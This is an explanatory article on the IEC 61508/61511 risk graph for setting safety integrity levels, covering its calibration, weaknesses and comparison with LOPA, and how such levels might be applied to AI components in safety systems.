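# The IEC 61508 risk graph and its use for sorting AI systems by risk

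## How a risk graph turns four judgements into a safety integrity level

A risk graph is a decision chart for working out how reliable a piece of safety equipment has to be. Its user makes four judgements about one hazard: how bad the consequence would be, how much of the time people are in the danger zone, whether they could get away, and how often the dangerous event would happen. The user follows a branch for each judgement, and the branches lead to one of four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The chart comes from two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards on functional safety, the engineering of automatic protection. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants such as refineries, chemical works and gas platforms.

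### A vessel and its trip

In a simple example, a vessel holds gas under pressure beside an operator's station that is staffed around the clock. A control system keeps the pressure in range. If the controller fails, or a valve downstream sticks shut, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts and kills the operator. So the designers add an automatic trip, made up of a separate sensor, a logic unit and a valve, which shuts off the inflow once the pressure passes a limit. IEC (2016) works through a similar example in Part 3 of IEC 61511.

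The trip performs a *safety function*, an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a specific hazard arises. Each time it must act to prevent harm is a *demand*. Suppose that without the trip the vessel would burst once in five years, and that the company accepts one such burst in 10,000 years. The accepted level is the *tolerable risk*, which the company must set, within the law, before the analysis starts. Dividing the unprotected risk by the tolerable risk gives the *risk reduction factor* (RRF), which is 2,000 here. The trip may therefore fail on at most one demand in 2,000, a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) of 0.0005. The risk that remains with the trip in place is the *residual risk*.

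A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of values for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and each band is ten times stricter than the one below it. A PFD of 0.0005 falls in SIL 3.

| SIL | PFD, for functions that seldom act | RRF | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
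| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) uses a car to explain why there are two SIL scales. An airbag sits idle for years, so the harm it fails to prevent depends on how often the car crashes and on the chance that it fails to inflate in a crash. Steering is in constant use and its failure can cause an accident by itself, so the accident rate is the failure rate, and a probability per demand has no meaning. Part 5 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) sets the boundary between the scales at one demand a year. Up to that frequency, a function is in low demand mode and its SIL stands for a PFD. Above it, the function is in high demand or continuous mode and its SIL stands for a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

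The double meaning causes confusion. Foord and colleagues describe a device that has two different SILs. It fails on average once in 50 years and protects against two hazards, one that comes up 25 times a year and another that comes up once in ten years. For the frequent hazard, one failure in 50 years is SIL 1. But the frequent demands also test the device about every two weeks, or 0.04 years, so they soon reveal any hidden fault. The average PFD of a regularly tested device is the test interval divided by twice the mean time to failure, which here is 0.04 / (2 × 50), or 0.0004. The same device therefore achieves SIL 3 for the rare hazard.

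The scale stops at SIL 4 because IEC will not accept a claim that a single electronic safety system has a probability of failure on demand below 0.00001, or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC regards these limits as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

### A requirement on the protection

SIL 3 describes how much the trip must reduce the risk, not how dangerous the vessel is. The required SIL can fall even if the vessel holds the same gas at the same pressure. Suppose the company fits an independent relief valve, a mechanical device for which Foord and colleagues would usually allow a risk reduction factor of 100. The trip then needs a factor of only 20, which is SIL 1. If the company also moves the operator's station so that people are near the vessel a tenth of the time, the trip needs a factor of 2 and no SIL.

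In the experience of Foord and colleagues, process plants very rarely need SIL 4. They treat a result of SIL 3 or 4 as a sign that the plant needs redesign, and they advise engineers who get one to check whether the plant relies too heavily on its automatic trips.

A SIL combines a target failure figure with requirements on how people design and check the system. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, whose frequency engineers can estimate fairly well, from systematic failures such as design faults and software errors, whose probability they generally cannot estimate. Duplicate channels of identical hardware work well against random failures but do little against a software error in both channels. The standard therefore uses the design and checking requirements to address systematic failures. A developer who meets all the requirements may claim the target failure figure, even though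 nobody has measured the software's contribution to it.

### Where the graph comes from

The risk graph is older than both IEC standards. Torres-Echeverria's *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination* traces it to the 1994 edition of DIN V 19250, a German standard for measurement and control equipment. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, engineers first used it for machinery, and some still think it suits machinery best. They describe it as an extension of the risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. The graph also accounts for whether anyone is present and whether they can escape, which a plain matrix leaves out.

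IEC later included the graph in Part 5 of IEC 61508 and Part 3 of IEC 61511. In both, it is in an "informative" annex, which means that it is an example and not a requirement. According to its caption, the 2010 example "illustrates general principles only", and IEC does not mandate any particular way of determining a SIL. IEC adds in the 2016 text for process plants that using one of the annexed methods does not guarantee compliance with the standard. A company that wants to use the graph has to calibrate it, which means setting the graph's ranges to match the risk that the company will tolerate.

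The 2010 edition of Part 5 is still current in December 2026. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published it, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The graph will probably stay the same, because CENELEC's *prEN IEC 61508-5:2025* (2025), the draft sent out for a European vote, keeps the risk graph annex and lists only editorial changes. For the process industries, the full set of IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) released in February still contains the 2016 edition of Part 3.

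### The four parameters

C, F, P and W stand for consequence, exposure, avoidance and demand rate. The example ranges below come from IEC 61511, as Torres-Echeverria summarises them.

**Consequence (C)** is the number of people in the area multiplied by their vulnerability, which is the chance that the event kills someone who is there. The example vulnerabilities are 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material, 0.1 for a large one, 0.5 for a large one that is likely to ignite or is highly toxic, and 1 for a rupture or explosion. CA means minor injury, CB covers 0.01 to 0.1 probable deaths, CC more than 0.1 and up to 1, and CD more than 1. One operator beside a bursting vessel gives 1 × 1 = 1, the top of the CC range. IEC 61511 also includes versions of the graph for environmental damage and loss of assets.

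**Exposure (F)** is the fraction of time that somebody occupies the danger zone. FA means less than 10% and FB means 10% or more. The station by the vessel is FB because someone is there day and night. Foord and colleagues report on a compressor building where staff spent at most 20 minutes a day, or about 1.4% of the time, which is well within FA.

**Avoidance (P)** is the chance of escaping the hazard once the protection has failed. The user must assume PB, no reliable escape, unless all three of the following conditions hold. Something must alert the operator that the safety system has failed. There must be independent means to shut the process down or to let everyone reach a safe area. The time between the alert and the hazardous event must exceed an hour or be definitely long enough for what people have to do. For example, a vessel that bursts minutes after its trip fails is PB.

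**Demand rate (W)** is how often the hazardous event would occur without the safety function under assessment. Its bands depend on a calibration factor, D. W1 is less than 0.1D a year, W2 is from 0.1D to D, and W3 is from D to 10D. Above 10D, the function needs a higher integrity than the chart covers. Lundteigen and Rausand set D at 1 in their example, so W2 covers events that would occur between once in ten years and once a year, such as a vessel bursting once in five years.

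W, the demand rate, is how often the trip is needed after other safeguards have acted. People tend to confuse it with how often something first goes wrong. If an alarm would let the operator deal with nine pressure surges out of ten, only the tenth is a demand on the trip. Other safeguards enter the graph mostly by lowering W, and the chart has no separate branch for an alarm or a relief valve.

### Reading the chart

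The user starts at the left and follows C, then F, then P. Branches merge along the way, so the thirteen possible paths end in only six rows, which engineers label X1 to X6. The user then uses W to choose one of three columns. The entries below come from the automation company ABB's version of the chart.

| Row | Paths that end there | W3 | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | CA | a | --- | --- |
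| X2 | CB FA PA | 1 | a | --- |
| X3 | CB FA PB, CB FB PA, CC FA PA | 2 | 1 | a |
| X4 | CB FB PB, CC FA PB, CC FB PA, CD FA PA | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| X5 | CC FB PB, CD FA PB, CD FB PA | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X6 | CD FB PB | b | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are SILs. Three dashes mean no safety requirement. An "a" means no special safety requirement. A protective function may still be worth having, but it need not meet any SIL. A "b" means a single safety function is not enough, so the designers must change the process or add other protection.

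The vessel follows the path CC, FB, PB to row X5, where W2 gives SIL 3, the same answer as the direct calculation. Changing W alone changes the required SIL. If better control equipment cut the bursts to one in twenty years, W1 would apply and the trip would need only SIL 2. If the vessel would burst twice a year, W3 would apply and the trip would need SIL 4.

That last answer may not be reliable. With D at 1, the W3 column covers one to ten demands a year, which is high demand mode. In that mode a SIL stands for a failure rate, and the PFD arithmetic no longer holds. IEC cautions that functions in high demand or continuous mode may need techniques other than those in its annexes.

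### Why adding up branches works

A chart with no visible arithmetic can match a calculation because the designer of the chart has already done the multiplication. Lundteigen and Rausand give the formula for filling in the cells:

PFD = f / (F × P × W)

Here f is the tolerable frequency for the consequence class, F is the fraction of time that people are present, P is the probability that they fail to escape, and W is the demand rate. For the vessel, that is 0.0001 / (1 × 1 × 0.2), or 0.0005. Turning the formula upside down gives the risk reduction factor, and taking logarithms turns its products into sums:

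log RRF = log F + log P + log W − log f

In base-10 logarithms, the vessel's total is 0 + 0 − 0.7 + 4 = 3.3. This falls within SIL 3, which covers risk reduction factors from 1,000 to 10,000, or logarithms from 3 to 4.

Each step in the chart stands for roughly a factor of ten, which adds 1 to the logarithm. This applies to going from W2 to W3, from 10% occupancy to full occupancy, or from one consequence class to the next if the company tolerates the worse accident a tenth as often. Each SIL also spans a factor of ten, so every step moves the answer by one level. This is why different hazards can share a row. For example, CD FA PB and CC FB PB both end in X5 because ten times the deaths and a tenth of the exposure cancel out.

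Lundteigen and Rausand put the chance of failing to escape under PA at 0.3, so by their figure a good escape route cuts the risk to about a third. In the chart as printed, PA lowers the requirement by a whole level, which corresponds to a tenfold reduction in risk.

### What users gain

The graph's main attraction is speed. Foord and colleagues, consultants who applied IEC 61511 to real plants, averaged about 25 functions a day with it. They managed about 5 a day with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each protection and compares the result with an explicit target. At those rates, a plant with 300 functions would need about 12 working days with the graph and 60 with LOPA. The assessment also needs operators, process engineers and instrument engineers in the same room, and the plant can hardly spare them.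 A group can follow the graph's branches on a wall and argue about each one, whereas Foord and colleagues found LOPA less visual and harder to run as a team exercise.

Speed matters because most functions need only a low SIL or none. On an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues call reasonably typical, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. This is a single installation, and they stress that the numbers vary widely from site to site; a platform of that size would often have one SIL 3 function as well. Still, a coarse method is useful if it screens out nine functions in ten. It can also save money, because raising one function by one level costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to an estimate cited by Torres-Echeverria.

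Some functions are hard to screen this way. Fire and gas detection acts only after something has leaked or caught fire, perhaps once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, and the outcome can be anything from one injury to a major loss of life. Foord and colleagues found that such demand rates are too low for the scales of most risk graphs, and they prefer LOPA or a full quantitative analysis for these functions. They would also go straight to LOPA on a small job, with fewer than ten functions and decent reliability data. For a large new plant, they recommend using the graph for every function first, then LOPA for those rated SIL 2 or above. On the gas platform, one function out of 300 would have needed LOPA, the slower method.

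## Calibration and its weaknesses

A user can follow a risk graph to SIL 3 without learning how many deaths SIL 3 would still allow. That number depends on how the company has calibrated CC, FB and W2, and the graphs printed in the standards are uncalibrated. Torres-Echeverria cites C. De Salis, who wrote a 2011 guide to risk graphs for chemical engineers, as saying that the IEC examples are not tied to any particular plant or risk target. *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) describes firms that put the example graph straight into their written procedures, apparently without choosing a target first.

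### Setting the ranges

The company has to decide whose risk to limit. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the most exposed person dies. Group risk counts all the deaths a site could cause. A calibration for one does not cover the other, so Primatech's *Use of Risk Matrices and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination*, a note from an American process safety consultancy, recommends a separate calibration for each.

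The next step is to set a tolerable level of risk. Wass (2004), in *Practical Guidelines and Procedure for SIL Ranking Under IEC 61508/61511*, chose group risk and started from the limits of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The HSE considers an accident that kills 50 people unacceptable if a single industrial activity would cause it more than once in 5,000 years, and broadly acceptable at a hundredth of that rate. Wass aimed for the middle, once in 50,000 years. The HSE's scale allows an accident that kills one person to happen fifty times as often, so the whole site may have one such accident in 1,000 years. He assumed that the site has 100 separate scenarios that could each kill one person, which he believes is typical, and so allowed each scenario one death in 100,000 years.

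Finally, the company fits the graph to that figure. F and P usually have only two settings each, so the company mostly adjusts the ranges of C and W. For each cell of his graph, Wass divided the target by the middle of the W band, then by 1 or 0.1 for presence and again by 1 or 0.1 for failure to escape. If the demand comes once in ten years, somebody is always there and nobody can get away, the permitted probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, at the strict end of SIL 3.

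In IEC 61511, the factor D calibrates W, since changing D moves all three bands together. With D at 1, the vessel's trip needed SIL 3. A company willing to accept only a tenth as many deaths could set D at 0.1, which would put the vessel in W3, and the trip would need SIL 4. IEC leaves the value of D to the user, who must also consider the other risks that the same people face.

Those other risks can greatly change the required SIL. In a hypothetical example from Pearce and colleagues, a trip that stops furnace tubes from bursting might need SIL 1 on a plant with only three potentially fatal hazards but SIL 3 on a plant with 100, because each hazard gets a much smaller share of the total tolerable risk. The required SIL therefore depends partly on how many other hazards the site has, and Wass's calibration uses an assumed number.

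### The spread behind one answer

Even a calibrated graph is coarse. Gulland (2004), in *Methods of Determining Safety Integrity Level (SIL) Requirements*, calculated how coarse it is on the path CC, FB, PB, W2, the same path that gave the vessel's trip SIL 3. His W2 band runs from once in 3 years to once in 30 years, which amounts to setting D at about a third.

| Quantity | Highest risk within the bands | Lowest risk within the bands |
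|---|---|---|
| Probable deaths if people are present (CC) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fraction of time present (FB) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of failing to escape (PB) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Demand rate (W2) | once in 3 years | once in 30 years |
| Unprotected risk | one death in 3 years | one death in 30,000 years |
| PFD allowed by SIL 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Residual risk | one death in 3,000 years | one death in 300 million years |

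The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100,000 because the calculation multiplies five quantities, and each may vary tenfold. The worst case is about 30 times worse than the target of one death in 100,000 years. The geometric mean of the two ends, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is about one death in a million years, which is ten times better than the target.

That average is somewhat reassuring for a site with many functions. Suppose there are 20 functions like this one, and each quantity is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale. The expected residual risk is then about one death in 330,000 years per function, or one in 16,000 years for all 20, well below the combined target of one in 5,000 years. But a single function at the worst end of its bands contributes one death in 3,000 years, which exceeds the target for all 20.

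Foord and colleagues, including Gulland, would rely on the risk graph only where many functions protect against different hazards and each hazard is a small part of the total risk, so that the graph's errors are likely to average out. They argue that the graph meets the legal requirement for a "suitable" and "sufficient" assessment only under these conditions. Gulland also advises companies to calibrate the graph so that the average residual risk is well below the target, and users to pick the more demanding range whenever they are unsure.

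Better ranges cannot remove the spread completely. *Safety integrity level (SIL) versus full quantitative risk value* (Fuchs and Zajicek, 2013) simulated the IEC 61508 graph with 130,321 sets of ranges, varying the ratio between neighbouring bands from 2 to 20 for each of the four parameters. In every set, at least two SILs covered overlapping amounts of risk, so two hazards with the same risk could get different SILs. The test is strict because any overlap counts as a failure, even if it involves an unlikely combination of values. It does not measure how often a user would get the wrong SIL.

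### The rival calculation

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) avoids much of this spread by using a separate number for each factor. Foord and colleagues applied it to their compressor building, where staff spend at most 1/72 of the day. The hazard was an explosion that could kill two people. The control system would fail once in ten years, and the escaping gas would ignite one time in ten because the building contains only explosion-proof equipment. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 1/72 gives 0.00014 a year, or about one fatal explosion in 7,200 years. The target was one in 10 million years, so the trip's PFD could be at most 0.0007, which is SIL 3.

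LOPA also requires the team to add up all the causes of the same accident. Another cause here was the closure of a downstream valve, which the team could only estimate would happen between once a year and once in ten years. For that cause alone, the required level ranged from SIL 2 to SIL 3. LOPA results therefore also vary wherever the data are poor, but the worksheet shows where the variation comes from.

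### Faults in the parameters, and some replies

Baybutt complains in *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* that F and P each offer only two choices. For the near-empty compressor building, a graph calibrated in Wass's way would use a factor of 0.1 instead of 1/72, which would push the trip to the border of SIL 4. This error in F is on the safe side, because the graph never assumes that people are present less than they really are. For P, however, the same factor of 0.1 understates the risk threefold if Lundteigen and Rausand's figure for a good escape route is right.

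Baybutt also objects that the definitions overlap. Under the older definition of P, the user has to consider five things at once, including whether skilled people supervise the process, how fast the danger develops and what the plant's safety record has been. A good record might also persuade the same user to choose a lower W, which would give the plant credit for that record twice. IEC 61511 reduces the problem by setting three strict conditions for claiming a good chance of escape, but doesn't remove it, because an assessment team still has to decide which safeguards belong under W. Wass found that design teams tend to list many features that seem to prevent the hazard, some of which turn out not to be independent.

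W is the hardest parameter to estimate, and De Salis notes that people struggle to put a number on it. In Wass's experience, teams without a trained risk assessor cannot make realistic estimates for anything rarer than about once in 3 to 33 years. Pearce and colleagues give their teams a table of typical failure rates to start from, such as 0.5 a year for a level control valve and 0.09 a year for a pressure control valve. The table helps teams estimate how often the first failure in the chain occurs, but they must still work out how many of those failures get past the other safeguards. LOPA includes that calculation explicitly and does not require anyone to guess W.

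Neither the risk graph nor LOPA deals well with common cause failure, where one cause disables several protections at once. Suppose an alarm and an automatic quench system each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, both fail one time in 100. If both need the same power supply, and it is down one time in 50, they fail together at least one time in 50. A LOPA team can respond by adjusting a number or by leaving one of the two protections out of the calculation. According to De Salis, a risk graph allows no such adjustment unless its designer provides for it. Torres-Echeverria recommends calculating the effect with other quantitative methods, such as fault trees.

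The graph also cannot add up risk across a site. Primatech considers this a serious defect because it regards only overall risk as truly significant. Even a single function may protect against several scenarios, and the user has to find a way to combine their risks before using the graph. Wass divides a site-wide target among the scenarios, which partly solves the problem but works only if the number of scenarios is about right. He calculates that with 100 scenarios, a SIL 1 trip leaves an expected loss of 0.0002 lives over 20 years. At the £10 million per life used for high-hazard plants, that would justify spending about £2,000 on a better trip. With ten scenarios, the calibration allows each one ten times the risk, and the justified spending rises to £20,000.

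The open-ended scales also cause problems. W1 has no lower limit and CD has no upper limit, so the example graph treats a demand once in 100 years the same as one in 10,000 years, and two deaths the same as 50. Foord and colleagues therefore used LOPA for a pipeline fire that could escalate about once in 430 years if nobody isolated the line, and might kill up to 50 people. After allowing for ignition and flame direction, they estimated one such accident in 26,000 years. The target of one in 10 million years then required a risk reduction factor of 385, or SIL 2. Wass keeps the graph but gives it seven frequency bands, which extends the scale but makes the chart larger and adds more very rare events to estimate.

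### Does the graph err on the safe side?

Users often forgive these faults because they believe the graph overstates the SIL. De Salis thinks the IEC 61508 graph usually does. Baybutt thinks vague definitions may push the SIL too high, but that a choice between only two levels can err in either direction. Torres-Echeverria treats this overstatement as an assumption that the analyst has to verify, and Gulland's worst case, 30 times over the target, is a good reason to do so. Wass's calibration is conservative for F but uses the middle of each W band, so a hazard at the top of the band occurs about three times as often as the calibration allows for.

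An experiment on machinery also counts against the assumption. In *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) applied the tools to the same 20 hazardous situations. Two teams rated each situation separately and then settled their few differences. The researchers converted every result to a percentage of the tool's highest risk level, and the average over all tools was 69%. The two risk graphs in the sample averaged 50% and 51%, and both tended to underestimate the high-risk situations. One of them gave a situation with possible death or amputation only the second of six levels, while 16 tools gave it their top rating.

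That graph has only two classes of severity, so losing a fingertip counts the same as dying, and 15 of its 24 possible outcomes are in the two lowest levels. The IEC graph has four classes and a different layout, and its output is a SIL, so the study's result does not apply to it directly. The study also had no independent measure of the true risk, so "underestimate" here means a lower rating than the other tools gave. Still, a four-parameter graph can give low ratings, and whether it does depends on how someone filled in its cells.

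### Whether assessors agree

In that experiment, trained researchers worked from carefully written descriptions, which minimized human disagreement. Ordinary assessors disagree more. Pearce and colleagues found that different groups using the risk graph on the same system do not always reach the same SIL, and they cite Norwegian work by Hauge, Hokstad and Onshus, which found that a new group would very likely reach a different SIL.

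The best numbers come from the car industry, which has its own version of the SIL, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Assessors rate severity, exposure and controllability, which closely resemble C, F and P, and a table turns the ratings into a level. The levels rise from QM, for ordinary quality management, through A to D. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues gave 12 practitioners two hazards of a slow driverless pod to assess: running into a pedestrian or cyclist, and braking for no reason. The practitioners worked in three groups of four for four rounds of 25 minutes, and the researchers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds.

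In the first round, the three groups gave three different levels for each hazard. In the second, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM, three levels lower. The researchers then gave the groups rules that tied severity and controllability to measurable things such as speed and distance. In the third round, the groups again gave three different levels for each hazard. In the last round, they agreed for the first time, but on only one of the two hazards, the unexpected braking, which they all rated A.

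The experiment had three groups and no comparison group without the rules, so it cannot show that the rules produced the agreement. The practitioners had also discussed the same hazards four times by then. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because eight of the 12 were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the technical committee discussions on the car standard. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, yet for the collision it varied more than either of the other ratings. Several participants said they had filled gaps in the description with their own assumptions.

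Clearer wording may help with some parameters more than others. *Risk assessment in safety of machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2018) tested five flaws in how tools define their parameters, mostly on users from industry. The flaws did not all have the same effect, and judging the probability of harm was a further problem.

### Repairs

Baybutt's own graph replaces the question about W with a look-up table. It follows an accident from the initiating cause (I), through enablers (E) and safeguards (S), to the consequences (C). An enabler is a condition that must hold for the accident to continue, such as someone being present. The user finds the type of failure in the table and reads off a level, for example I5 for a leaking pump seal. The levels stand for frequencies that rise tenfold at each step, from once in 100,000 years for I1 to once a year for I6, but the user doesn't see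 these frequencies. Enablers can reduce the risk tenfold, and safeguards are deliberately capped at a hundredfold reduction because they may fail together.

In his example, a relief valve sticks open and releases toxic gas near operators. This happens once in 100 years, which is rated I4. The operators are present less than a tenth of the time, which is rated E1 and gives a factor of 0.1. Gas detectors, alarms and the operators' response together count as one safeguard of the weaker kind, S2, which gives another factor of 0.1. That leaves one harmful release in 10,000 years. It could kill several people, so the consequence is C5 and the graph requires SIL 1.

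Baybutt calibrated this graph to a tolerable fatality risk of 1 in 10,000 per year per scenario. Wass allowed 1 in 100,000 for a single death, so the same hazard could come out one SIL lower on Baybutt's graph. The figures reflect different decisions about how much risk to accept, but the finished chart doesn't show either figure. Baybutt expects his tables to make assessors more consistent, which is plausible, but he offers only two worked examples as support and no trial in which separate teams rate the same hazards.

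De Salis made similar changes. His graph uses the frequency of the initiating event instead of W, has a separate parameter for other layers of protection, and records the values behind each choice. He believes a graph designed this way can match LOPA. Torres-Echeverria agrees that it could come close but warns that it may then take about as much work as LOPA, and speed was the main reason for using a graph.

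In an ordinary risk graph, an increase in occupancy from 9% to 11% moves it from FA to FB, which can change the SIL. A fuzzy risk graph lets a value belong partly to both bands, so the result changes gradually. *An alternative approach to safety integrity level determination* (Ouazraoui and Nait-Said, 2019) applies this method to two accident scenarios at one installation and obtains a value on a continuous scale instead of a whole SIL. The method makes the result less sensitive to where a boundary falls, but it cannot supply an unknown demand rate, and someone still has to calibrate its rules against a tolerable risk.

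The most practical fix is the two-pass method that Foord and colleagues recommend, which applies LOPA to every function the graph rates SIL 2 or above. Wass's procedure also requires a second pass from SIL 2 upwards, by LOPA or fault tree. The second pass catches overstated SILs before the company pays for equipment it does not need, but a function that the graph wrongly rates below SIL 2 never reaches it. On the gas platform with 300 functions, 299 would stop at the graph. A company could test its calibration by running LOPA on a random sample of those. At five functions a day, a sample of 25 would take a working week.

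## Integrity levels for AI components inside safety systems

None of the four judgements in the risk graph depends on how the safety equipment works inside, so the vessel's trip would still need SIL 3 if a neural network replaced its logic unit. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, start from this point in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that hazard analysis treats every control system as a black box, so assessors can find the SIL for an AI system by the usual methods.

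The required level then depends on what happens when the output is wrong. Braband and Schäbe say that a nursing robot that hands out medicine or carries patients surely needs a SIL, while face recognition may or may not, depending on what it switches on. They think an assistance system normally needs none if a human can always override it. That seems too generous, because Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, mentions at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver, who could have taken over, did not react. In the risk graph, the chance to override belongs under P and would have to meet that parameter's strict conditions.

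### Proving that a learned component is reliable enough

The graph gives the reliability a component needs, but someone still has to show that the component achieves it. As *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains, software does not wear out, and a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, so developers meet higher SILs by using more rigorous techniques.

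Software checking works best with a written specification, because reviewers can compare the program with it line by line. A neural network that detects pedestrians learns from training data, and nobody specifies which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian, so reviewers cannot do much of the usual checking. Ladkin says that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software whose inner workings are hard to analyse.

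Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned component as a statistical model that will sometimes be wrong, and counting its errors against the same failure budget as the hardware's. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1, so the hardware might get 0.05 and the AI 0.05. Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The AI's 0.05 must cover the chance of a dangerous misclassification, α, and an allowance of 2γ for the chance that the training sample gave misleading estimates. Setting α at 0.025 and γ at 0.0125 uses all of it. At SIL 4, where the upper limit is 0.0001, an equal split would leave the AI only 0.00005.

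The calculation works because they assume the measurements are normally distributed, which is why they call the example academic. Nobody knows the true distribution of camera images. They leave as a research challenge the slightly harder task of making a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when the underlying model is unknown. They argue that if nobody can do this, at least some classes of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety.

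The other option is to run the component for a long time and count failures. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure is about 34,000 years, or 34 years for 1,000 units running day and night. Both figures fit the statistical rule of thumb that after N failure-free trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. By the same rule, the vessel's trip, with its PFD of 0.0005, would have to pass 6,000 demands in a row. Real demands come once every five years, so the developers would have to simulate them, and the result would be only as good as the simulation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that testing alone is not enough where people need very high confidence.

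*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts railway safety requirements with the 80–99% accuracy typically targeted for AI models. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. The gap is real, but accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while a railway SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. A classifier that is 99% accurate and processes ten images a second makes 360 mistakes an hour. Most of these may be harmless if the next image is classified correctly, or the classifier may miss the same person in fifty consecutive images. Developers have to decide which errors count as dangerous failures before they can compare accuracy with a SIL.

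### What IEC 61508 advises

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists artificial intelligence among its design techniques. The 2010 edition marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read this as close to a ban. One reason they give is that AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. They also find equally rigid positions in the related standards for trains, process plants and machinery.

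Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", and Part 7 of the standard describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance. In their view, IEC was worried that a control system might change itself unpredictably after a fault. A neural network that interprets sensor data from the first day would be a planned feature rather than a reaction to a fault.

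The wording supports Braband and Schäbe, but their reading doesn't help a developer much. A neural network that interprets a sensor is also hard to understand, predict and test, and the 2010 edition has no recognised set of measures for it. Sovrano and Masetti expected an edition harmonised with EU law, or a replacement, by 2024, and thought it would probably allow the use of AI. The third edition has not been published yet.

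### Sorting AI by technology and by use

ISO and IEC published a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report includes an example scheme that sorts AI in two ways.

The first is by technology class. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are sufficient only with extra methods, such as additional verification. Class III covers AI for which no known methods are adequate. One component can contain technology from several classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

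The second is by usage level, which describes how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus extra requirements | No known adequate method |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making such decisions, for example in diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus extra requirements | No known adequate method |
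| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system; the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus extra requirements | No known adequate method |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system; the resulting function cannot make such decisions | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus extra requirements | No known adequate method |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus extra requirements | No known adequate method |
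| D | Is outside the safety function and isolated from it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before it enters service. Only at level D may it continue to learn.

SIL does not appear in this table, so a SIL 1 function and a SIL 4 function can share a cell. The risk graph sets how reliable the function must be, and the table indicates whether there is a known way to demonstrate that reliability. The table is least helpful at the boundary between Class II and Class III, because a developer with a new kind of model usually does not know yet whether adequate methods exist.

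Level C is directly relevant to the graph because its example is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If an AI controller kept the vessel's pressure steadier, W2 could become W1 and the trip would need only SIL 2. But level C is also meant to include AI that adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the company relies on the AI controller to justify buying a cheaper trip, the controller's failure becomes critical. It is safer to leave the improvement out of W unless somebody can prove it.

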